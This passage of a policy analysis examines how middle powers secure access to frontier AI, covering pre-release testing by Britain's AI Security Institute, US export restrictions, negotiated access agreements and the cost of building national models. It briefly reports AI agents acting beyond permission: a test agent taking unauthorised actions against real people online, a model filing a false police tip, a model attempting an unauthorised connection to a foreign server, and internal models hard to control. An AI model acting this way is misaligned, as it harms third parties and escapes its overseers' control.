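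AISI has also had an accident during its own testing. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. Staff had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

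The incident changed the impression left by AISI's earlier results. When the trends report came out, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Officials learned more from those 10 runs about how agents behave with filters off and an open connection than they would have from half a dozen years of tests without an incident. But the incident also gives developers and the American government an argument for caution about whom they trust with unreleased models. AISI's quick disclosure partly answers that argument, and American developers have had similar failures in their own tests.

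### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the National Cyber Director's office. The aim, according to a senior administration official who spoke to Politico, was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said this was right "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

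Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models.

Anthropic had also kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it.

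The accounts differ on whether this was Anthropic's own choice. Politico treated the missing model as a sign that the company was going along with the White House. Kelly counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, the first apparently being Mythos 5.1, which suggests that the company was making the decision. Anthropic's announcement fits Politico's reading better, since it tied wider access to talks with the government. But the announcement doesn't make clear whether officials had asked Anthropic to keep this model from AISI in particular, or whether AISI was excluded by a general limit to American users. OpenAI's position is simpler, because the reports describe a request to the company and mention no earlier refusal.

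The official's claim about a standing policy is also hard to check. AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch in June, so if the policy already existed, American agencies must have either finished first or made an exception.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer, especially for Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models with AISI but did not require them to.

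In those weeks, AISI could still test Opus 5.5 as a customer, with the filters on, but any weakness it found would already be in a model the public was using. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even this way, because no British organisation could buy it. AISI therefore had the least access to the kind of model that most worries governments, one with strong hacking abilities and fewer safeguards.

The American case for testing new models first is reasonable up to a point. If a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, the American government will want to repair them before anyone else sees the model. But British hospitals run much of the same software, and attackers will not wait for them to repair it. Two teams testing at once would also probably find more flaws than one. A short American head start would do little harm if AISI still had time for its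 own tests before the launch. But if American agencies use all 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 and the company then launches immediately, AISI gets no time to test the model before launch.

The administration had still not published its framework two days after the reported reversal, as Conner noted, so AISI regained access without learning what would cause it to lose access again.

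### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-release testing covers only models that developers plan to release. Developers also use models internally, sometimes for months before selling them, and they may never sell some of them. A foreign government has no contract for such a model, no account through which to try it, and no launch date by which to request a test. Laws that apply when a company puts a product on the market may not cover it either. The developer has commercial secrets to protect, and its own government may see the model as a national advantage.

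On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

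An article based on insiders' accounts cannot show how dangerous the models are, but the two companies did not dismiss the concern as imaginary when they replied. It is awkward for a dependent state to have learned of this from a news site. If the companies do keep their best models to themselves, AISI's tests of released models will lag behind what the developers already have.

Models that developers keep for internal use still matter abroad, because developers use them to build the models they sell. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. As AI systems do more of this work, each generation has more influence on the next, so a foreign ministry may buy a model that an untested model helped to design. The extreme case, in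 which AI develops better AI with no human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement.

AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence of this speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Their main conclusion, which they also called highly uncertain, was that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

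Burnham read these passages to Parliament's Liaison Committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

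Burnham used stronger language than his advisers. He told the committee that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come much closer in recent months, and he spoke of a "dangerous tipping point". He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports support his worry about misuse, but they are not evidence about what happens inside the developers' laboratories.

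To follow the automation of research, a government would want to know how much of the work AI agents do, how often staff overrule them and what has gone wrong. That evidence has to come largely from the companies. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but readers can't judge them without seeing the text, and a foreign government is in much the same position. In October, Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, treated even a single report on the companies' work towards self-improving AI as a rare look inside.

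Even American officials sometimes learn late of problems with American models. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the site had belonged to a police force in Lisbon, the Portuguese government would have depended on the company to find the mistake and choose to report it.

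### Evaluators inside the laboratories

One remedy is to put outside experts in developers' offices, where they could see internal models before anyone decides to sell them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give testers a fixed period to examine an internal model, which they don't have now.

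American law would give these powers to the US government. A foreign government would benefit indirectly if evaluators made a model safer for everyone, but it would see the findings only if the US government or the company shared them.

Other American proposals have the same limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework whose main requirement is that CAISI evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could launch if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that government assessors might work faster than a new private industry of assessors because there are about five frontier laboratories to cover.

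In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They argued that the public and lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They made no requests on behalf of foreign governments, which know less about these models than the Senate does.

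Export orders are also a practical obstacle to placing foreign experts in American laboratories. The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a British evaluator working in San Francisco would have lost access that evening along with everyone else. Any placement agreement would need an exemption from such orders.

Burnham's proposal is the most open to a foreign role. On 30 November he set out four principles for discussion under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They are independent verification by experts, who might work inside the laboratories; openness from developers to governments about risks, with quick reporting of incidents; human control at every level; and getting the most public benefit from AI. He called the principles the start of a conversation, and they do not specify who would choose the experts, which governments would see their reports or what would happen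 if a company refused. He said people in leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed, so the companies may be more willing to agree than their secrecy suggests.

### Other testing bodies

Few dependent states could build their own version of AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have similar organisations, often set up with British help. In 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network. A new body, such as Germany's, has to win developers' confidence without the three years of test results that AISI has, and even AISI's record did not protect it in September.

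CAISI has much more leverage than any of its foreign counterparts, because a developer that turns it away risks offending the Commerce Department, which controls exports. AISI can offer developers useful findings in return for access, but it has no comparable way to put pressure on them.

The institutes mainly share methods. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on good testing practice and to exchange research findings. Several national institutes, as well as evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. A small country can use Inspect to check a released model in its own language and on its own officials' tasks, which foreign testers are unlikely to do for it.

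Institutes cannot easily share their access to models with one another. A developer that gives AISI access to an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to the Australian or Japanese government, and AISI would risk its own access if it passed on details the company considered confidential. A network of institutes could in principle bargain as a group by refusing to give any developer a favourable report unless every member had access. That would work only if developers valued the group's approval more than a quick launch. It would also divide the network, because the American institute already has the access the others would be asking for.

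Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help British companies become trusted testers, especially for critical infrastructure, and to research how to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. This is a sensible precaution, since nobody in Washington can stop AISI from testing a product on sale in Britain. But it would not replace early access, which sometimes lets AISI get a serious flaw fixed before any client has the model, rather than having a certified British firm find it after launch and warn its client.

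### Chinese models

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have an arrangement like the one the American companies have with AISI. Governments outside China have mainly studied Chinese models after release, when the weights are public. AISI, for instance, has compared the hacking abilities of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed ones.

Open weights make up for some of the lost time. A tester can run the model on its own machines, remove its safeguards, look at its internal workings and repeat a test years later on the same version, without asking the developer. No customer can do this with a closed American model. Testers cannot learn from the weights what data the developer used or why it made its choices. Anyone else can also have a copy by the time testers start work, so the developer cannot take the model back if they find a dangerous ability.

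Private companies can also do this kind of checking. Researchers at Canada's Cohere reported that, during a security test, a Qwen model from China's Alibaba tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China. A letter to the American director of national intelligence, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, cites the case with the caveat that it does not establish deliberate malice. Weights alone cannot contact a server, so the model must have made the attempt through software that let it act. A ministry that controls that software can block and record such connections, whichever country the model comes from.

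## The case for negotiating guaranteed access

Most governments get frontier AI on terms that a developer wrote for all its customers. Supporters of negotiated access would replace those terms with long-term agreements that name the models a country may use and limit how a supplier can withdraw them. They expect most countries to keep importing frontier AI whatever they do, so they focus on the terms of purchase.

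*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, makes this case. It defines sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices about how it uses AI, which does not require owning the models. By this definition, a country that shuts out foreign models to stay independent loses some of its sovereignty, because its hospitals, companies and armed forces have worse tools than their counterparts abroad. Song and colleagues also expect more of the value to come from applications than from models. A model helps taxpayers only once the tax office builds it into its work, so a government with few engineers may do more good by having them build applications than by having them train a weaker model of its own.

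In *Import Imperatives*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a weaker model might not be good enough, because small differences between models could decide close contests. Financial trading firms already build expensive infrastructure to gain microseconds on their rivals, and he expects other industries to become more like trading. Officials with weaker AI may also not keep up if companies and campaigners use strong AI to produce legal challenges and regulatory filings in bulk. Attackers can use stolen or jailbroken models, so a country's defenders need models at least as good. Leicht claims only that some important tasks will probably need the best model, and that a responsible government should not give up access on the chance that they won't.

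A country that needs frontier models could try to train one, but the largest data centre of 2026 would cost about $46 billion at typical rates. Leicht says that even the most ambitious middle-power projects aim only to match the capacity America had a year earlier. He thinks the most dangerous position may be that of a government that sees how important AI is but counts on a national developer to reach the frontier. A government that has ignored AI can still change course after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will hear that the work is going well, and may wait another year or two. It also has a political reason to push officials and companies towards the national product, because a minister who buys the foreign one admits that the subsidy failed. Leicht's example is French civil servants who, he says, start each meeting by struggling with an official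 substitute for Zoom before switching to the telephone, though this is more a joke than evidence.

Chatham House calls the aim "informed dependence". It says a state that aligns with the United States or China should write down what each side owes the other, keep enough technical staff to test foreign systems, and prepare a way out. It offers this as one route among several and warns that a country that aligns itself this way is gambling on a single superpower's continued willingness and ability to provide access.

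### What an agreement would contain

Leicht proposes framework agreements between a government and the main developers. The agreements would cover the models the government itself uses and set guarantees for the contracts that the country's companies sign later, so that a regional bank, for example, would not have to bargain with OpenAI alone.

He wants a different defence for each way a developer might fail a buyer. If the developer raises prices or supplies a weaker version, the buyer needs software that also works with rival models. If computing capacity runs short and the developer serves its home market first, the buyer needs inference from several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and its own territory, since nobody can stockpile AI as they do oil. No contract fully protects against a complete cutoff, so for that case the buyer needs some secure infrastructure of its own and an ally's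 weaker model to run on it.

Song and colleagues recommend that governments sign multi-year agreements and seek minimum amounts of compute for priority sectors, stable prices, uninterrupted service, emergency access and a right to audit. Chatham House's list of terms includes data protection and the conditions under which either side may suspend the agreement. The table combines these ideas into seven clauses and applies them to the events of 12 June 2026, when Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

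| Clause | What the buyer would ask for | If only Anthropic had signed | If the US government had signed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Named models and their successors, including restricted ones such as Mythos 5 | No protection for the two models in the letter | Commerce could have exempted allied agencies at once, as it exempted American organisations two weeks later |
| Notice | A fixed period, say 30 days, before any suspension | Failed, because the letter took effect that evening | Time to switch models, unless the clause had an exception for emergencies |
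| Continuity | A working model for critical services at all times | Partly worked, if the buyer had already tested its software on Claude Opus 4.8 | A standing licence for hospitals, power companies and network defenders |
| Hosting | A copy of the model in a data centre on national soil | Failed if Anthropic still controlled the copy | Permission to export the weights, agreed in advance |
| Data protection | Limits on what the companies keep, and a right to retrieve it | Unaffected, because the letter concerned access to the models | Limits on American demands for data under the CLOUD Act |
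| Testing | Early access for the buyer's testers, and again after each change | Failed until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | Foreign testers could have tried the new filter before Fable 5 returned |
| Remedies | Refunds, damages or a right to leave early | A refund, but probably no damages | A duty to consult, or compensation from the US government |

Contracts commonly excuse a party from performing when the law forbids it, and no company would promise to defy an export order that carries criminal penalties. A ministry might have recovered its fees for the days it lacked Fable 5, but those fees would have been a small part of its loss if a large software project had stopped.

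Without Washington's help, the continuity clause would have been the most useful. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running throughout, so a contract could have required the company to maintain that version for a fixed period, and the ministry could have rehearsed switching to it. This fallback works only when an order names particular models. If an order covered everything a developer sells, the ministry would need a model from another company, and perhaps from another country.

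Hosting a model on national soil helps less than it seems to, because the letter would have bound Anthropic as much in a German data centre as in an American one. The model could have kept running if the German government had held the weights itself, but Anthropic would first have had to hand over the weights, its most valuable property, and Washington would have had to allow the export.

The US government would surely want an emergency exception to any notice clause, and its officials treated the June jailbreak as an emergency. The value of the clause would then depend on who decides what an emergency is. A compromise might let US officials suspend access immediately, but the suspension would lapse after a few days unless they showed the ally their evidence.

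### What governments have signed so far

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most governments in negotiating access. In May 2025 it and the United States announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership" and a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi (US Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The agreement reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati AI company G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

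In return the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", in the words of the White House, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to keep American technology from reaching others. Song and colleagues add that it accepted limits on working with China.

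The first chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the announcement. The UAE Embassy in Washington expects the first 500 megawatts, a tenth of the campus's planned capacity, to come online in 2026.

The UAE probably could not enforce any of this. When the two governments met in March 2026, the United States called its chip commitments "ironclad", as The National (2026) and Middle East AI News reported. But the State Department promised continued access to chips on the condition of "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). American officials judge that compliance, and the Export Administration Regulations allow BIS to suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The UAE's protection comes from what it can withhold, above all the $1.4 trillion it has pledged to invest in the United States.

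Politics has also affected the terms of access. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* reported that Washington had widened Emirati companies' access to chips to reward the country's support for American security interests. Washington could presumably also reduce a country's access after a quarrel.

The arrangement also did not protect Emirati users in June, when they lost Fable 5 with everyone else, about a month after the first chips arrived. Chatham House nevertheless counts access to advanced American models among the UAE's gains. Qatar's newer deal also emphasises hardware. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres that American companies operate. Qatar must meet security requirements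 and check who its customers are, and BIS will monitor both. The announcement does not mention access to models.

The American AI Exports Program includes models in the packages that American diplomats offer to foreign buyers. Groups of companies assemble these packages, which also contain chips, data systems, security and applications. The International Trade Administration (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the programme, received 78 applications. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The programme's name now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

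Most of the American AI Exports Program's benefits go to the sellers, which get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority when agencies refer projects for federal finance. The International Trade Administration warns in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) that selection guarantees neither an export licence nor financing. None of the listed benefits gives a foreign ministry the right to keep using a model it has paid for. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published the day before the June letter, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals the industry would pursue anyway. A government guarantee of continued service would fit that advice, since no company can offer one alone.

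Some governments have dealt with developers directly. In early June 2026 the EU negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within days the Commerce letter barred every foreigner from the model. This is the clearest test so far of a promise made only by the developer. The promise failed even though ENISA, a public body that defends networks, is about as sympathetic a customer as such an agreement could have.

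Abu Dhabi made several agreements with OpenAI on 2 November, after its crown prince met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They are meant to transform government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). If such a deal is only a memorandum, like AISI's with Google DeepMind, the government also needs a purchase contract to get firm rights. Leicht finds most of OpenAI's country deals too narrow to supply a whole economy. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to the right design, but it has stalled.

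Countries without the Gulf states' wealth have other things to trade. Song and colleagues describe a $1 billion plan by Microsoft and G42 to build a geothermal-powered data-centre campus in Kenya and a cloud region for East Africa. Kenya offers power and a site, and keeps control of its data and procurement rules. It would still get its frontier models from abroad, but it would have more say over the infrastructure that serves them.

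### When Washington overrules the developer

The ENISA case illustrates the main objection to this approach, that a company cannot guarantee access that its government may forbid. Supporters can answer that export orders are only one danger. Customers also face price rises, capacity shortages and unannounced model changes, and a developer can make binding promises about all of these. Leicht admits that a supplier could still invent a shortage that no contract covers. Even so, under normal conditions a ministry with a negotiated contract is better off than one with a standard subscription.

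To guarantee access in extraordinary circumstances, the US government would have to make a promise of its own. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which grew out of a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the June letter, discusses "assured access" to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. This would address the American concern better than a ban on all foreigners does. If officials fear that Russian or Chinese intelligence might obtain a model, an ally that screens its users and reports misuse reduces that risk.

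Some evidence suggests Washington would consider guaranteeing access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that after lifting the controls, the administration was continuing with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which was due to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But Commerce kept the power to withdraw access, and the Stanford memo itself lists distrust of American assurances as an obstacle. It also says that states with nothing Washington wants are unlikely to get such a bargain. Song and colleagues suggest that these states negotiate in regional blocs to pool their demand.

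In his last reply, Leicht concedes part of the point. He would have a country buy most of its AI from America, run national security applications on its own secure infrastructure, and keep a weaker developer in business as a reserve. European allies could share the cost of keeping Mistral as theirs. This makes the proposal more credible but more expensive, because the reserve costs money even in years when nobody needs it. Some of the national champions he warns against would also survive, provided governments do not force anyone to use them.

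### The price in other policies

An agreement may also restrict a country's dealings with China. In the American exports programme, packages may not include subcontractors or local partners from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, or use Chinese open-weight models. These rules apply only to the package, so a ministry could in principle buy an American package for its hospitals and run a Chinese model elsewhere. The UAE accepted broader limits. Chatham House warns that a country that aligns with one power loses access to its rival's technology and markets.

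Leicht prefers America to China as a partner for most middle powers, though he accepts that some will do well by playing the two against each other. A stronger argument for negotiating is that countries face American restrictions whether or not they have an agreement. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely to let chips leak to others. The bureau also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

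Joining a friendly group does not reliably spare a country from licence requirements. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* names Singapore as a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group for economic security in AI, chips and minerals, yet Singapore is on the new licence list. A country that limits its business with China in exchange for access should therefore ask for a specific licence or exemption.

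A government that negotiates guaranteed access would probably also have to give up some control over domestic regulation. Chatham House warns that a junior partner may have to adopt the stronger power's standards even when its public prefers different ones. Song and colleagues, who favour access, also say that countries whose rules differ sharply from those of the major AI powers may find it harder to get frontier models. This matters most to a government that wants to impose legal duties on the developers it buys from.

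Brazil's experience suggests that firm rules don't necessarily drive suppliers away. Song and colleagues report that Microsoft committed $2.7 billion there and Amazon's cloud company $1.8 billion, under rules that included requirements to reinvest and operate locally. However, investment in data centres is weaker evidence about access to models. The November rule also favours the same American companies. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements, while a Brazilian company needs a licence for the same chips. The Brazilian government would need such chips to run its own fallback, so under an agreement that covered only models, both its main supply and its fallback would depend on American permission.

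## The case for building frontier models at home or jointly

Supporters of building frontier models argue that only a state that trains its own can be sure of keeping access to them. In June 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its negotiated access to Mythos 5 within days. If it had been running an equivalent model trained in Europe, the US Commerce Department would have had no American supplier to write to.

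A government can also download an open-weight model that somebody else trained, and nobody can take that copy away. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that producers may withhold later generations, and that China might do so if, for example, attackers turned Chinese models against Chinese interests. A state with a working developer could replace an ageing model itself.

A government that pays to train a model can also decide how it is built. It can choose the training data, the requests the model refuses and the languages it handles best, and it can have its own testers examine the model from the start. A ministry that buys a closed service can do little more than ask the developer what data it used and which requests the model refuses.

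Even a weaker national model might improve a country's bargaining position. The memo from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that domestic capacity may deter a supplier from cutting a country off, because doing so would cause less harm. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo shows that allies will pay to duplicate a system and can make it work. But a frontier model is out of date in about a year, while a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more.

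The claim that a builder "cannot be cut off" is slightly too strong, because the chips would still come from American designers. But a chip embargo would work slowly, because installed chips keep running. A state with its own model and data centre would have years to adjust, whereas Anthropic's customers lost their service the same evening. A state that trained its model on rented American cloud servers would have much less protection.

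### Four ways to organise the work

| Form | Who pays | Who governs | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| National developer | One government and private investors | The company, under conditions attached to public money | That government and paying customers |
| Joint public laboratory, like CERN | Member governments, by an agreed formula | A council of member states | Every member, for its officials and companies |
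| Industrial consortium, like Airbus | Companies, with state loans or grants | The partner companies | Customers, on commercial terms |
| "Third stack" | Each member pays for its own part and promises to buy from the others | Governments, through common standards and purchasing rules | Members, which choose among compatible products |

A national developer is the simplest to set up, since only one government has to agree. Startup Coalition's *Trump's Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* argued for a British one straight after the June letter. The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, and one of those companies, CosineAI, had just announced plans for a British sovereign model. The group, which lobbies for start-ups, called these "the right answers" but far too small. Its members would benefit from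 a bigger budget, but the figures support its claim, since £500 million would pay for only a fraction of one large cluster.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual template for a joint public laboratory. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each on its council. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER. It compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries would share the cost of training, then each would run the model on its own machines as much as it needed. The essay proposes a few core sites, contributions in money or in kind, and licences for members.

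The essay also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes researchers such as a Canadian working in California, who may not want to leave. To recruit them, a joint laboratory would have to offer pay and computing power close to what they have now.

Switzerland's Apertus is a small working example of a public model. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* presents the coalition behind Apertus as a new kind of cooperation, in which countries share infrastructure without first negotiating a treaty. This arrangement may suit a modest research model, but a project costing tens of billions would need firm commitments about who pays and what happens if a member leaves.

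Airbus began as a partnership of French and German aircraft makers with government backing. Japan's Noetra is a similar partnership within one country. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a Japanese government agency selected the venture, 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, and its research participants include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It is developing models for robots and factories, and Brookings would like Europe and South Korea to work with it. The deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha is already international. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as part of a wider attempt to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

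Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) calls for a full set of layers, from chips to applications, alongside the American and Chinese stacks. Europe would lead it, ideally with the United States as a partner. The think tank's 2026 paper proposes "modular sovereignty", in which members share the largest training runs, some computing power, testing and carefully governed data, and each country then builds its own applications. Public bodies would promise to buy from suppliers across the coalition, giving them steady revenue and data from real use.

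*Programmable Sovereignty*, from the Portulans Institute, calls a similar division of labour "coordinated specialisation" and cites the EU's joint supercomputing body as a precedent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists sharing sovereignty as one of four strategies for middle powers.

Brookings aims the coalition at hospitals, power grids, ports and factories, where it thinks buyers will care more about who controls a system than about its price. That makes the plan more realistic, but also narrower. A model that runs a port well would not find software flaws the way Mythos 5 does, so members would still want access to American models for that.

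### What three years at the frontier would cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cost rises more slowly than compute because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year.

Estimating a budget requires a starting cost as well as a growth rate. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy's figures, put training programmes for 2026 models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and those for late 2027 at $1 billion to $3 billion per model. If a frontier run cost $500 million in 2026 and costs kept growing at the same rate, a coalition that trained one model a year would pay $1.75 billion in 2027, $6.1 billion in 2028 and $21.4 billion in 2029, or about $29 billion over the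 three years. At that growth rate, the total is about 59 times the 2026 cost, so a starting cost of $200 million gives $12 billion and one of $1 billion gives $59 billion.

This covers only the final runs, but developers also pay for experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, a coalition would need about $20 billion a year to match Anthropic's research spending.

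| What the coalition pays for | Assumption | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run a year | $0.5bn in 2026, growing 3.5-fold a year | $1.8bn | $6.1bn | $21.4bn | $29bn |
| A leading developer's research compute | $20bn a year, without growth | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn | $60bn |
| The same research compute, with growth | $20bn in 2026, doubling each year | $40bn | $80bn | $160bn | $280bn |
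| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38bn to build over two years, then $0.9bn a year to run | $19bn | $19bn | $0.9bn | $39bn |

The rows overlap, since the data centre would supply some of the compute in the others. Doubling each year is a cautious assumption. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, which even Anthropic can hardly sustain, the three-year bill for research compute would exceed $1.6 trillion.

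The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce roughly $33 trillion of goods and services a year. Spending $280 billion over three years would take about 0.3 per cent of their output, which they could afford if they agreed to it. Brookings reaches a similar conclusion about a broader programme that also includes energy and chips. That programme would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. Brookings considers the obstacles for Europe political and legal rather than financial.

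Delay is harder to overcome than a lack of money. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a coalition that committed its money in January 2027 would open one in early 2029. The largest site today by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, a year before the coalition's data centre would open.

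### Why cheaper training helps latecomers only partly

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Woodward and Rogoyski use an older estimate that the necessary compute halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year. On the newer estimate, a developer could match a $500 million model from 2026 for about $83 million in 2027 and $14 million in 2028. On the older one, matching it would cost about $177 million in 2027 and $63 million in 2028. A determined middle power could therefore afford to build a model that matches the frontier of a year or two earlier.

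The leaders use the same savings to go further. If each year their compute grows fivefold and their methods improve sixfold, the combined effect is 30-fold. Suppose a coalition matches their training compute today and never adds to it. Three years later, the leaders are using 125 times as much. If the coalition learns every new method as soon as they do, its models will have improved as much as they would have with 216 times the compute. The leaders reached that point after about 19 months, so the coalition is about 17 months behind. If it learns none of the new methods, it is the full three years behind. The calculation assumes that both trends continue and that new methods work equally well at smaller scale, but it suggests that know-how matters at least as much as chips for a latecomer.

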